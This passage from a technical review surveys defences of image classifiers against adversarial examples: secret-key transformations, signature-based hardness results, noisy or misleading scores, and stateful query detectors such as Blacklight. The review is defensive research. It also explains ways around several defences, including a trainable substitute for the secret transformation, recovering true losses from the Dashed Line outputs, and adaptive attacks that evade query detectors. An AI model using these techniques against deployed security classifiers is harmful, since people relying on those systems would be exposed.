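The proof also covers only perturbations inside the radius. Sharad and colleagues cite the "shadow attack", which makes larger changes that people still can't notice. It produces a wrong label together with a certificate that the label is robust.

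## Can a secret key keep the attacker from searching the right model?

A keyed classifier draws its random values once, before training, and the defender keeps them secret, whereas a randomised classifier draws new values for every input. The keyed network trains only on images that have passed through one secret transformation, so it can adapt to that transformation and lose little accuracy. The attacker may know the method, the architecture and the training data, but without the key they have to search some other model and hope that the adversarial examples they find also fool the keyed one.

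Keeping only the key secret follows Kerckhoffs' principle, and the defender can replace a leaked key by retraining. But the analogy with cryptography is loose, because a cipher key with one wrong bit is normally as useless as a random one, whereas classifiers with different keys still learn the same task and so may share many weaknesses.

### Fifteen channels with separate keys

The simplest keyed defence shuffles all the pixels of an image in a secret order. This destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks rely on, and it raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 21% to 47%. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a gentler transformation. It rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and leaves the coarse ones unchanged. Within one band of finer patterns, the key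 determines which ones are inverted. The system then turns the result back into an image and classifies it. It does this in several channels, each with its own key and network, and adds up their probabilities.

Their grey-box attacker knows the architecture, the general method and the training data, but not the keys or the system's internal results. These are the error rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack:

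| System | No attack | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 keyed channels | 19.2% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| 3 keyed channels | 21.2% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| 3 channels that delete a fixed band | 21.1% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

The version in the last row has no secret key, because it deletes three fixed bands of patterns, one per channel. It still did nearly as well as three keyed channels, which undermines the case for the key.

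A longer account of the defence, *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), helps explain why. The attacker made the Carlini-Wagner examples on an undefended network with κ = 0, so they barely crossed its decision boundary. Many of them failed even on a second undefended network that differed only in its starting parameters. The 2020 paper also ran a much better test, in which the attacker builds a copy of the whole system with different keys. However, the only attack used in that test changes one, three or five pixels without using gradients, and it raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point. The paper did not try a large κ or a gradient attack on a keyed copy.

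### A different key for each family of devices

If a manufacturer puts the same network in every security camera, an attacker can buy a cheap home model and use it to prepare examples for a camera in a bank. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, tried to stop this by building a key into each network. One part of the key is a polynomial with a limit, such as

2x² + 3x + 5 < 6,

where x is the output of a unit inside the network. Training penalises outputs that break the rule, so clean images rarely do. If an input breaks it later, the system raises an alarm. The key also sets random scaling factors inside the network, which should make the gradients of differently keyed networks less alike.

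The researchers made examples on one keyed ResNet-18 and sent them to another with a very different key:

| Attack | Mean L2 size | Accuracy left | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | 1.0 | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| One gradient step, ε = 0.05 | 2.5 | 44.7% | 0.8% |
| One gradient step, ε = 0.15 | 7.1 | 24.0% | 93.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.1 | 20.6% | 95.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 12.6 | 15.7% | 98.6% |

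The alarm caught nearly all the Carlini-Wagner examples, but their perturbations were about thirty times as large as the 0.33 that the original attack needed on CIFAR-10. The attack used very large steps, so the result is weak evidence of how the alarm would perform against a more careful search. A single gradient step at ε = 0.05 is more worrying, because it fooled the second network on more than half the images and almost never set off the alarm. On MNIST, with a much smaller network, high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples cut accuracy to as low as 14.5%, and the alarm flagged only 24% of them.

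Shumailov and colleagues accept that someone who can feed inputs to a device and watch its outputs can attack that device. They aim to stop the attack from spreading to other devices. Training a separate network for every cheap camera would cost too much, so they suggest grouping devices into several dozen families, with separate keys for customers such as banks.

### Scrambling small blocks

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) cuts each image into small blocks and applies the same secret change to every block, which preserves the overall layout. A block of 4 × 4 colour pixels holds 48 values. Pixel shuffling, introduced in their earlier *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), puts these values in a secret order. Bit flipping subtracts half of them from 255, so that 200 becomes 55.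 FFX encryption replaces half of them with the output of a cipher.

The attacker has the network's weights but not the key. The last four columns give the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10. An undefended network had 95.5% accuracy on clean images, and both Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent fooled it every time.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner | Projected gradient descent | After a key search | From a copy with another key |
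|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 91.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Bit flipping | 93.4% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 77.8% | 1.5% |
| FFX encryption | 92.3% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

The Carlini-Wagner column is weak evidence. The attacker ran the stolen network behind a randomly chosen key, used κ = 0 and accepted any wrong label. A network behind the wrong key probably misclassifies many clean images already. Those images meet the attack's success condition from the start, so it returns them almost unchanged.

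AprilPyone and Kiya also report 91.5% accuracy for FFX encryption under projected gradient descent, against 46.4% for a fast form of adversarial training. The comparison is uneven because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained model.

The key search starts from a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the network classifies more images correctly. It goes through all 1,128 pairs of entries ten times, for at most 11,280 trials. This was enough to break bit flipping, which has about 32 trillion keys. The search works because a partly correct key gives partly correct classifications, so the attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer to the right key.

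### Queries that need no key

In the same paper, AprilPyone and Kiya also tested query attacks, but they again transformed the images with the attacker's own key. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, succeeded only 3% of the time against pixel shuffling. A real service applies its own key to whatever a user submits, so an attacker can query the right model without knowing the key.

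AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) repeated the test under these conditions in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*. SPSA succeeded 99.7% of the time, and two other attacks that need no gradients succeeded 99.9% and 98.9% of the time.

They therefore used nine models with different keys and took the majority vote as the label. One of them, the front-end model, scrambles blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and supplies the probabilities that users see. The other eight scramble blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. The success rates of the three attacks fell to between 0.8% and 8.9%, and clean accuracy was 95.6%.

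Much of this gain seems to come from leading the attacker to tune the image against an unusual front-end model that has only one vote in nine. When all nine models used 2 × 2 blocks, SPSA still succeeded 58.3% of the time, even though each model had its own key. Three models were enough to keep accuracy between 83.7% and 92.1% under attack, because the two hidden models can outvote the front-end. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test an attack that uses only the final label, which depends on all nine votes. They also did not try adversarial examples made on an undefended substitute, which may transfer well to the eight models with small blocks.

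### Going around the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to attack a stolen keyed network without searching for the key. The attacker puts a new, trainable network h in the place of the secret transformation and leaves the stolen classifier f unchanged. Training then minimises the ordinary classification loss,

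min over ψ of the average over (x, y) of L(f(h(x; ψ)), y),

where ψ stands for the parameters of h. The new part learns to turn normal images into something that the stolen classifier understands. It need not resemble the secret transformation. The attacker can then compute gradients through both parts and send the resulting examples to the real system.

This attack reduced accuracy under block-wise pixel shuffling to 0%, both at 8/255 in L-infinity and at 0.5 in L2. Transfer attacks had only reduced it to 69% under the same L2 budget, so the defence would have looked strong without an attack designed for it.

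Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence of their own, LINAC, which held up better. For each image, it trains a tiny network to predict the colour of every pixel from its position. A secret 64-bit number fixes the tiny network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the pixels. The classifier receives the tiny network's internal activations instead of the image. Clean accuracy was 93.1%, and these are the accuracies at 8/255 in L-infinity:

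| Where the attacker made the examples | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| An undefended network | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC models with other keys | 75.6% |
| Ten models with a LINAC variant that reconstructs the image | 51.2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 39.2% |
| All 23 substitutes, including a second adversarially trained one | 37.0% |
| The stolen classifier with a new front part | 35.3% |

The model is therefore less robust than the adversarially trained one from 2018, which kept 47% at this budget against an attacker with full knowledge. LINAC did better in L2, keeping 61.2% at a budget of 0.5. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders the attacks they tried, not that it is robust. It also requires roughly as much extra computation per image as running a very large network. Later proposals for keyed defences include *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using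 Pre-trained Model* (2023).

### Why a longer key may not help

Pixel shuffling with 4 × 4 blocks has 48! possible keys, or about 10^61, and LINAC has about 10^19. Having many possible keys helps protect a cipher because the attacker has to find the right one. To defeat these defences, the attacker only needs a perturbation that works under the right key, and a search under a wrong key may well produce one.

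Suppose that a perturbation made under one random key fools the models for 30% of all keys. If the attacker's tries are independent, the average number needed is

1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3,

and ten tries succeed 97% of the time. This is true whether the key has 10 bits or 10,000. The key protects about as well as a lock with 3.3 settings, which is less than two bits. A longer key helps only if it makes the models differ more and so lowers the 30%.

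Examples made on a copy of the pixel-shuffling model with another key succeeded 5.1% of the time, so by this measure the defence has the variety of about 20 settings instead of 10^61. This is a rough guide, because real tries are not independent. If the same 5% of images fail under every key, further tries don't help the attacker with the others. LINAC shows some of this effect. If each of the ten substitutes with other keys had left 90% accuracy, ten independent attempts would have reduced it to about 66%. A gradient-free attack left 76%, even though some of the substitutes did better than that on their own.

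Guessing keys was also an inefficient way to attack LINAC. Rusu and colleagues ran the stolen classifier with 100,000 random keys. It classified about 30% of clean images correctly on average and 57% with the best key, so no guess came close to replacing the real key. Yet a single adversarially trained network without a key produced much more effective adversarial examples than ten LINAC models with guessed keys.

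Different keys can also impose nearly the same constraint. Outputs in Sitatapatra's networks can't be negative, so the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 keeps x below about 0.28, and the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 keeps it below 0.22. Adversarial examples made under the second rule worked almost as well on a network with the first.

A defender who secretly picks 5 of 15 channels at random can choose from 3,003 combinations, but a perturbation that fools most of the channels will fool most of the combinations too.

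### A proof based on hidden groupings

A key would be more convincing with a proof that attackers can't get around it. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, prove something of this kind for an ensemble whose members learn secret groupings of the classes. Each member divides the classes at random into two groups and learns only to tell the groups apart, for example "cat, ship or frog" from everything else. Each class therefore has a codeword listing its group for every member. The system returns the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs, but gives no answer if even that codeword differs from the outputs in a share r or more of the places.

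Suppose the system has 500 members and an attacker wants it to classify a cat as a dog. About 250 members put cats and dogs in the same group, so their answers don't need to change. The attacker has to flip the other 250 without knowing which they are. If the perturbation fails on 40% of those, the answers differ from the dog codeword in about 100 places. With r = 0.1, the system tolerates fewer than 50 differences, so it rejects the image.

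In general, if every perturbation fails on at least a share δ of the members that separate the two classes, the chance of producing a given wrong class is at most

exp( −2M · (δ/2 − r)² ),

where M is the number of members and r is less than δ/2. For the example above, that is about 0.005%. With δ = 0.3 it is 8%, and with δ = 0.2 there is no guarantee. The defender can't make r very small either, because it has to exceed the members' ordinary error rate.

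The proof depends on the assumption about δ, which Shi and colleagues tested but did not prove. They made perturbations on an ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 network and tried them on 40 random groupings. The assumption held for most pairs of classes but often failed when the target was "frog". The members seem to learn to recognise frogs separately, whichever classes are grouped with them.

In a stronger test, the attacker would train a model for every possible grouping and search for a perturbation that works on most of them. An attacker could do this because the training data and method are public and, once cats and dogs are in different groups, the other eight classes allow only 2⁸ = 256 groupings. More classes would make this harder, but the defender would also need more members.

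The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses all queries in advance, so it doesn't cover most query attacks, in which each query depends on earlier answers. Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who trained a substitute model over ten rounds of queries, and the ensemble resisted the attack well for small r. But the substitute was a simple two-layer network, and the attack took only one gradient step.

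### Examples that exist but are hard to compute

Garg, Jha and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) that adversarial examples can exist even when no attacker with realistic computing power can find them. They start with any vulnerable classifier and add to each input x a digital signature of x and the public key needed to check it. The new classifier checks the signature first. It rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise passes x to the old classifier.

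An attacker who alters x needs a new signature, and forging one is computationally infeasible. The attacker could instead attach a different public key and sign with the matching private key. To prevent this, the construction encodes the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every signature until one worked.

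Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 5% of clean inputs and an attacker can fool it on 90%. Against the new one, an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds on about 5%, while one with unlimited computing power who can change inputs slightly more still succeeds on at least 90%. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. A second construction works without rejecting inputs, but only for a specially designed task.

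None of this makes an image classifier harder to fool, because the signature only proves that nobody has altered the input since it was signed. Photographs don't normally come with a signature, and harmless changes such as recompression would invalidate one. The proof also relies heavily on the budget, which counts changes to the attached public key in the same way as changes to the picture, although a viewer would never see changes to the key. If a real system accepted any attached key, an attacker could replace the key and sign the altered picture, and the system would accept it. Garg and colleagues present their result as evidence that computational hardness can help in principle, and leave image classification as an open question.

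They also proved a result in the other direction. If realistic attackers do worse than unlimited ones on data that is easy to generate, then some problems must have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find in typical cases. A defence of this kind must therefore rely on computational hardness. Large inputs alone don't guarantee this hardness. Two of the same researchers had shown that when the parts of an input are statistically independent, an attacker who can change only a limited number of them can find adversarial examples efficiently.

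Computational hardness can also hinder the defender by making a robust classifier too hard to learn. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes tasks for which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but learning it is computationally intractable for a broad class of algorithms. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened this result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, using a standard cryptographic assumption. Garg and colleagues combined such a task with their signatures. No efficient learning method can produce a classifier for the combined task that withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, but a classifier that withstands attackers with realistic computing power exists.

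## Can a defence make attacks by repeated queries too expensive?

A secret key gives little protection against an attacker who can send images to the keyed model, because the service applies the key to those images. Some defences therefore add noise to the answers, return misleading scores, or record past queries and reject new ones that look too similar. The attacker may still succeed, but the defender hopes that this will take more queries than the attacker can make.

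### How a query attack searches

If the service returns scores, most attacks try to lower the margin loss,

L(x) = score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes.

The classifier makes a mistake once L falls below zero. One approach is to estimate the gradient of L from finite differences:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [ L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x) ] / μ.

Each uᵢ is a random direction, and μ is the size of the nudge. If μ is 0.01 and a nudge raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.03, the formula adds 3uᵢ to the sum. If a nudge lowers the loss, the formula subtracts a multiple of uᵢ instead. With 50 directions, one estimate takes 51 queries. The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient in projected gradient descent. The NES attack works like this. The Bandits attack uses fewer queries because it reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels.

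Random search does without a gradient. The attacker tries one random change and keeps it only if the loss falls:

new x = x + μu if L(x + μu) < L(x), and x otherwise.

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, changes a square patch at a random position on each try, and each try takes one query. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 39.4% after 100 queries per image, and to 0.1% after 2,500.

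A label-only attack can't measure the loss, so it uses the boundary between classes instead. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model already mislabels and uses binary search between this image and the original to find a point near the boundary. It then nudges that point in many random directions and uses the labels to see which nudges cross the boundary, which lets it estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It takes a step in that direction, then uses another binary search to bring the image closer to the original.

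Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, measured how many queries five targeted attacks needed against undefended networks. These are the medians:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 3,066 |
| NES | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 957 | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 2,076 | 69,509 |
| NES, label-only version | Labels | 6,447 | over 100,000 |

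The comparison is rough because HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack used an L2 budget and the others used an L-infinity budget. Untargeted attacks usually need fewer queries.

### What noise costs the attacker

The random noise defence and the small noise defence are nearly identical. Both add fresh Gaussian noise to each image and classify it once. The randomised feature defence adds the noise to the network's internal features instead. None of them takes a vote over many noisy copies, and voting would also average out the noise for the attacker.

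In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. The noise lowered clean accuracy only from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet, but it made the loss vary between queries with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

Suppose that a step lowers the loss by 0.01 and each answer carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker compares two noisy answers, so the noise in their difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. That is seven times the change they want to measure, and a single comparison has the right sign only about 56% of the time. Averaging n pairs of answers divides the noise by √n. To bring it down to 0.005, the attacker needs

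n = 2 × 0.05² / 0.005² = 200 pairs,

or 400 queries for one step. The sign is then right about 98% of the time. A search with 100 such steps would take 40,000 queries.

The attacker can save most of those queries by using larger nudges. If a nudge changes the loss by 0.1 instead of 0.01, two pairs of queries give the same reliability. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) find that the defence's effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's nudge μ. Both act on the same image, so if the gradient has length ‖g‖, the nudge typically changes the loss by μ‖g‖ and the noise by ν‖g‖, and ‖g‖ cancels out of the ratio. Noise in the internal features works similarly, but its effect depends on the gradient with respect to those features, and therefore on the layer.

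But larger nudges also make the estimated gradient less accurate. When Qin and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the NES failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8% of images. A defender can therefore gain some protection by choosing ν larger than the nudges that work well for the attacker.

Their main theorem gives a number of queries that is enough for a gradient-estimating attack to converge. It grows with

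(ν/μ + 0.71)²,

so raising the ratio from 1 to 10 multiplies it by about 39. A second theorem limits how often noise can flip the sign of a comparison in a random search. Both are upper bounds. The defender would need lower bounds, which would show that no attack can manage with fewer queries and that noise flips the sign at least a certain share of the time. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this criticism in *Dashed Line Defense*.

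With Gaussian noise, no way of combining the answers beats averaging, so measuring that one step at that reliability takes at least 200 pairs. This doesn't set a minimum for a whole attack, because the attacker can choose steps that are easier to measure, and a search can make progress even if it gets many steps wrong.

### Attacks that average out the noise

Qin and colleagues tested attackers who send each image repeatedly and average the answers. They conclude that averaging helps only to a limited extent. Their results for NES on ImageNet support this. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 76.2% of images without averaging and on 78.1% with ten repeats, since the repeats used up queries needed for further steps. The noise was much less effective against Square Attack. The share of images on which that attack failed fell from 35.3% to 17.1% with ten repeats, and successful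 attacks still took only 328 queries on average.

Noise looks more useful when added to adversarial training than on its own. Qin and colleagues tuned the nudges and repeats for each attack. In their tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack failed on 10.1% of images with noise alone, 15.9% with adversarial training alone and 38.6% with both. The combined defence had 58.2% clean accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the undefended network.

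Noise disrupts label-only attacks more because they query images close to the decision boundary. Byun and colleagues found that their noise changed the label of 2.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but of about a quarter of the images that four label-only attacks submitted. On ImageNet, the noise reduced HopSkipJump's success rate after 20,000 queries from 99.6% to 8.4%.

Repeating each query and taking the most common label helped HopSkipJump only when the attacker had a very large query budget. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 queries in total, five repeats lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. With 200,000 queries, 20 repeats raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 queries, that attack would cost $200 per image and still fail more than half the time.

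Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can mislead the attacker, because a network's average output on noisy copies of an image differs from its output on the clean image. For example, the function xᵀx is 0 at x = 0, but its average over noisy inputs is the number of dimensions times σ², or about 15 for an ImageNet-sized image with σ = 0.01. This argument has limited force, because the attacker wants to fool the noisy classifier, and the average noisy output describes that classifier's behaviour.

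### Scores that point the wrong way

Random noise averages out, but a fixed distortion doesn't. Chen and colleagues' method, adversarial attack on attackers (AAA), changes the returned scores so that progress looks like failure. It divides the possible values of the loss into intervals of length 6 and reverses the trend inside each one:

returned loss = 2a − L,

where a is the middle of the interval. Between 0 and 6, a is 3, so a true loss of 5 comes back as 1 and a true loss of 4 as 2. An attacker who has made progress from 5 to 4 sees the loss rise and discards the change. Because one interval ends exactly at zero, the predicted label stays the same.

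Users also want to know how confident the model is, so AAA adjusts the logits to produce both the misleading loss and a corrected confidence. After the correction, predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The corrected confidence scores were more accurate than those of the undefended model.

After 2,500 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, AAA kept 80.6% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training and 49.2% for random noise. Its clean accuracy was 94.8%, the same as without a defence.

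An attacker who suspects this defence can reverse the attack by keeping the changes that raise the returned loss. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version in which the returned loss follows a sine curve, rising and falling within each interval. With this version, accuracy under the same reversed attack was 76.4%.

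Fu and colleagues weakened both versions with a simple change to the attack. Their attacker tries to lower the loss until 23 attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it until that stalls too, and keeps alternating. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% for the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% for the linear one. On a smooth curve, the returned loss always rises or falls for a while, so one of the two directions works until the curve turns.

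### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' own defence, from February 2026, breaks the curve into short pieces. It also uses intervals of length τ = 6, but each interval has two branches:

- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)
- lower branch: b + hτ − h(L − b)

Here b is the bottom of the interval and h is 0.3. Narrow stripes, each 0.12 wide, decide which branch applies, and the branches alternate from stripe to stripe. A few values from the interval between 0 and 6 show the effect:

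| True loss | Branch | Returned loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | lower | 0.30 |
| 4.1 | upper | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | lower | 0.66 |

When an attacker moves from 4.1 to 4.0, the loss drops from 4.67 to 0.60. From there, 3.9 and 3.8 look worse even though they are better candidates, and going back to 5.0 looks like an improvement. Alternating between lowering and raising the loss doesn't help much, because the useful direction changes with every stripe.

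Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the ordinary search rule for a version that picks the branch at random. If the loss starts at τ or above and each step changes it by less than s, the chance of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋,

even with unlimited queries, where p is the chance of the upper branch. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is 0.05%. In practice, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 27.7% of images for one network, so these assumptions evidently fail for many images. Square Attack's larger squares, for example, may change the loss by much more than 0.5.

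By another theorem, the alternating attacker must reverse direction at least 2⌊(τ − 2s)/s⌋ · p(1 − p) times on average. For the same values, the bound is five reversals. If each one follows 23 failed tries, the attacker wastes about 115 queries, a small part of a budget of 2,500.

These are the accuracies for an ImageNet WideResNet-50 under four versions of Square Attack, each with 2,500 queries. The third version accepts a worse candidate half the time. The fourth, simulated annealing, accepts worse candidates often at first and less often later:

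| Search rule | No defence | Random noise | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting half of the worse candidates | 36.4% | 52.8% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result, at 60.9%. However, that figure comes from simulated annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended network with 58.1%. If the most effective attack tried against a defence is this weak, the evaluation may be missing a much stronger one.

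The formulas suggest a way for an attacker who knows τ and h to calculate the true loss from the returned one. In the interval between 0 and 6, the upper branch returns values between 1.8 and 6, and the lower branch returns values between 0 and 1.8, so the attacker can tell which branch produced a returned loss and reverse its formula. A returned value of 4.53 comes from the upper branch, so the true loss is (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. A value of 0.60 comes from the lower branch, so the true loss is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. The same calculation works in every other interval.

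This attacker could run the ordinary Square Attack on the corrected losses with no extra queries. Fu and colleagues assume that attackers can't tell the branches apart, and they didn't test such an attack. They chose fixed stripes over a random choice of branch so that attackers couldn't identify the branches by sending the same image repeatedly. The defender could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker could probably work them out by recording the returned loss along a line of slightly different images.

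### The Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and the Dashed Line Defense distort the loss without considering how it depends on the pixels. The Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, does take this into account. It appeared in October 2026. Here the loss L is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and L̃ is the same gap in the returned probabilities ỹ. For each query, the defender looks for the ỹ that solves

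minimise ∇L(x) · ∇L̃(x), subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5,

where ŷ is the model's original list of probabilities. If the product is negative, an attacker who follows the returned scores downhill moves uphill on the true loss. The constraint limits how much the scores may change in total. Changing (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), for example, uses up 0.4 of the allowed 0.5.

The defender can't solve this exactly, because the gradient of the returned loss depends on the answer the defender is still choosing. Javeri and colleagues approximate the solution. They calculate how each logit changes with each pixel, assume that the returned logits would change in the same way, and work out the most misleading direction. A numerical optimiser then finds probabilities that match this direction as closely as the limit allows. The system rescales them to add up to 1 and restores the original top label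 if it has changed. On ImageNet, the optimiser adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. The defence makes classification about 15% slower.

The limit of 0.5 doesn't hold for the scores that users receive, probably because the rescaling comes after the optimisation. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Gradient Confusion's average distortion was 0.58 and its largest was 1.25, while AAA's average was 0.28. Gradient Confusion is therefore worse than AAA for users who rely on the confidence scores, although the predicted labels stay the same.

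These are the success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after at most 1,000 queries:

| Defence | Square, L-infinity | Square, L2 | Bandits, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 87.8% | 98.0% |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 24.9% | 41.5% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 47.3% | 12.8% | 25.1% |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 9.8% | 38.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 4.2% | 28.1% |

Gradient Confusion did best against both versions of Square Attack. The L-infinity attacks that still succeeded against it took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence. The images in those attacks were apparently so easy to attack that almost any of the first few perturbations worked, and misleading feedback can't prevent that. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, however, AAA did better against the L-infinity version, which succeeded 26.7% of the time against AAA and 33.8% against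 Gradient Confusion.

The theory explains only part of this protection. For very small random steps, the chance that the returned loss and the true loss change in opposite directions is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their gradients. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed at about 25° to 28°. At 28°, the returned loss changes in the wrong direction 16% of the time, and a step along the returned gradient still lowers the true loss 88% as fast as the best possible step. On ten ImageNet images, the average angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. All of these averages are below 90°, so following the returned gradient usually still lowered the true loss, whereas the theorem on gradient estimation guarantees a longer attack only if following it raises the true loss.

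Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The first sends each image ten times and averages the answers. The attacker gains nothing from this against Gradient Confusion, which always gives the same answer to the same image. The second, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. The more successful of the two reached a success rate of 30.1% against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against random logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA.

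Both attacks are general techniques that were not designed for Gradient Confusion. Javeri and colleagues don't say which norm they used in this test. If it was L-infinity, the adaptive attacks did slightly worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same network. The defence's robustness to an attacker who knows its optimisation problem is therefore still unknown.

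### Remembering earlier queries

A query attack sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can look for this pattern by keeping a record of past queries. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first such defence, stateful detection, in 2019. It uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measures how close each new list is to the nearest earlier ones.

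These comparisons become slow as the record grows, so stateful detection clears the record whenever it detects an attack and relies on the service to ban the attacker's account. When Li and colleagues let the attacker continue from a new account, stateful detection flagged fewer than 2% of the attack's queries on CIFAR-10, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues' Blacklight makes the comparison much faster by giving each image a short fingerprint:

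1. It rounds the pixel values to multiples of 50, so many small changes disappear.
2. It takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret random value and computes a hash, a short code that is practically impossible to reverse.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes and flags the image if more than 25 of them match those of any earlier query.

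One changed value affects at most 20 runs, so to change half of all the hashes, an attacker must push at least 77 well-spaced values across a rounding threshold.

Blacklight rejects every query it flags and keeps its record, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, it detected each of the five attacks after an average of 2 to 28 queries. It flagged 69% of the queries from Boundary Attack and at least 96% of those from each of the other four. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, and Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of clean images. Because it examines only the images, it works just as well when the attacker sees only labels.

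Li and colleagues tested several ways to evade Blacklight. An attacker could wait for Blacklight to clear its record, which it has to do from time to time, but with a daily reset the fastest attack would take about three years. Adding random noise to the queries made the attacks fail before the noise was strong enough to hide them. Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can estimate gradients perfectly and so needs very few queries. Blacklight detected all the attacks that imitated Carlini-Wagner and 81% of those that imitated projected gradient descent.

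One of their tests is less reassuring than they suggest. An attacker who knows all the settings except the secret value can change just enough pixels in each query to stay at the matching threshold. On CIFAR-10, this allowed 533 queries before the changes exceeded the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues call the attack impractical, but ECO needed a median of 760 queries without such precautions, so an attack only somewhat more efficient could finish within 533.

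*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an adaptive attack that defeated Blacklight and similar defences. When these defences reject a query, they reveal that it was too similar to an earlier one, and the attack exploits this. The attacker first sends test queries to learn key properties of the detector, then designs later queries to avoid rejection while still making progress towards an adversarial example. Adding these two stages to existing attacks raised their success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a reasonable number of queries.

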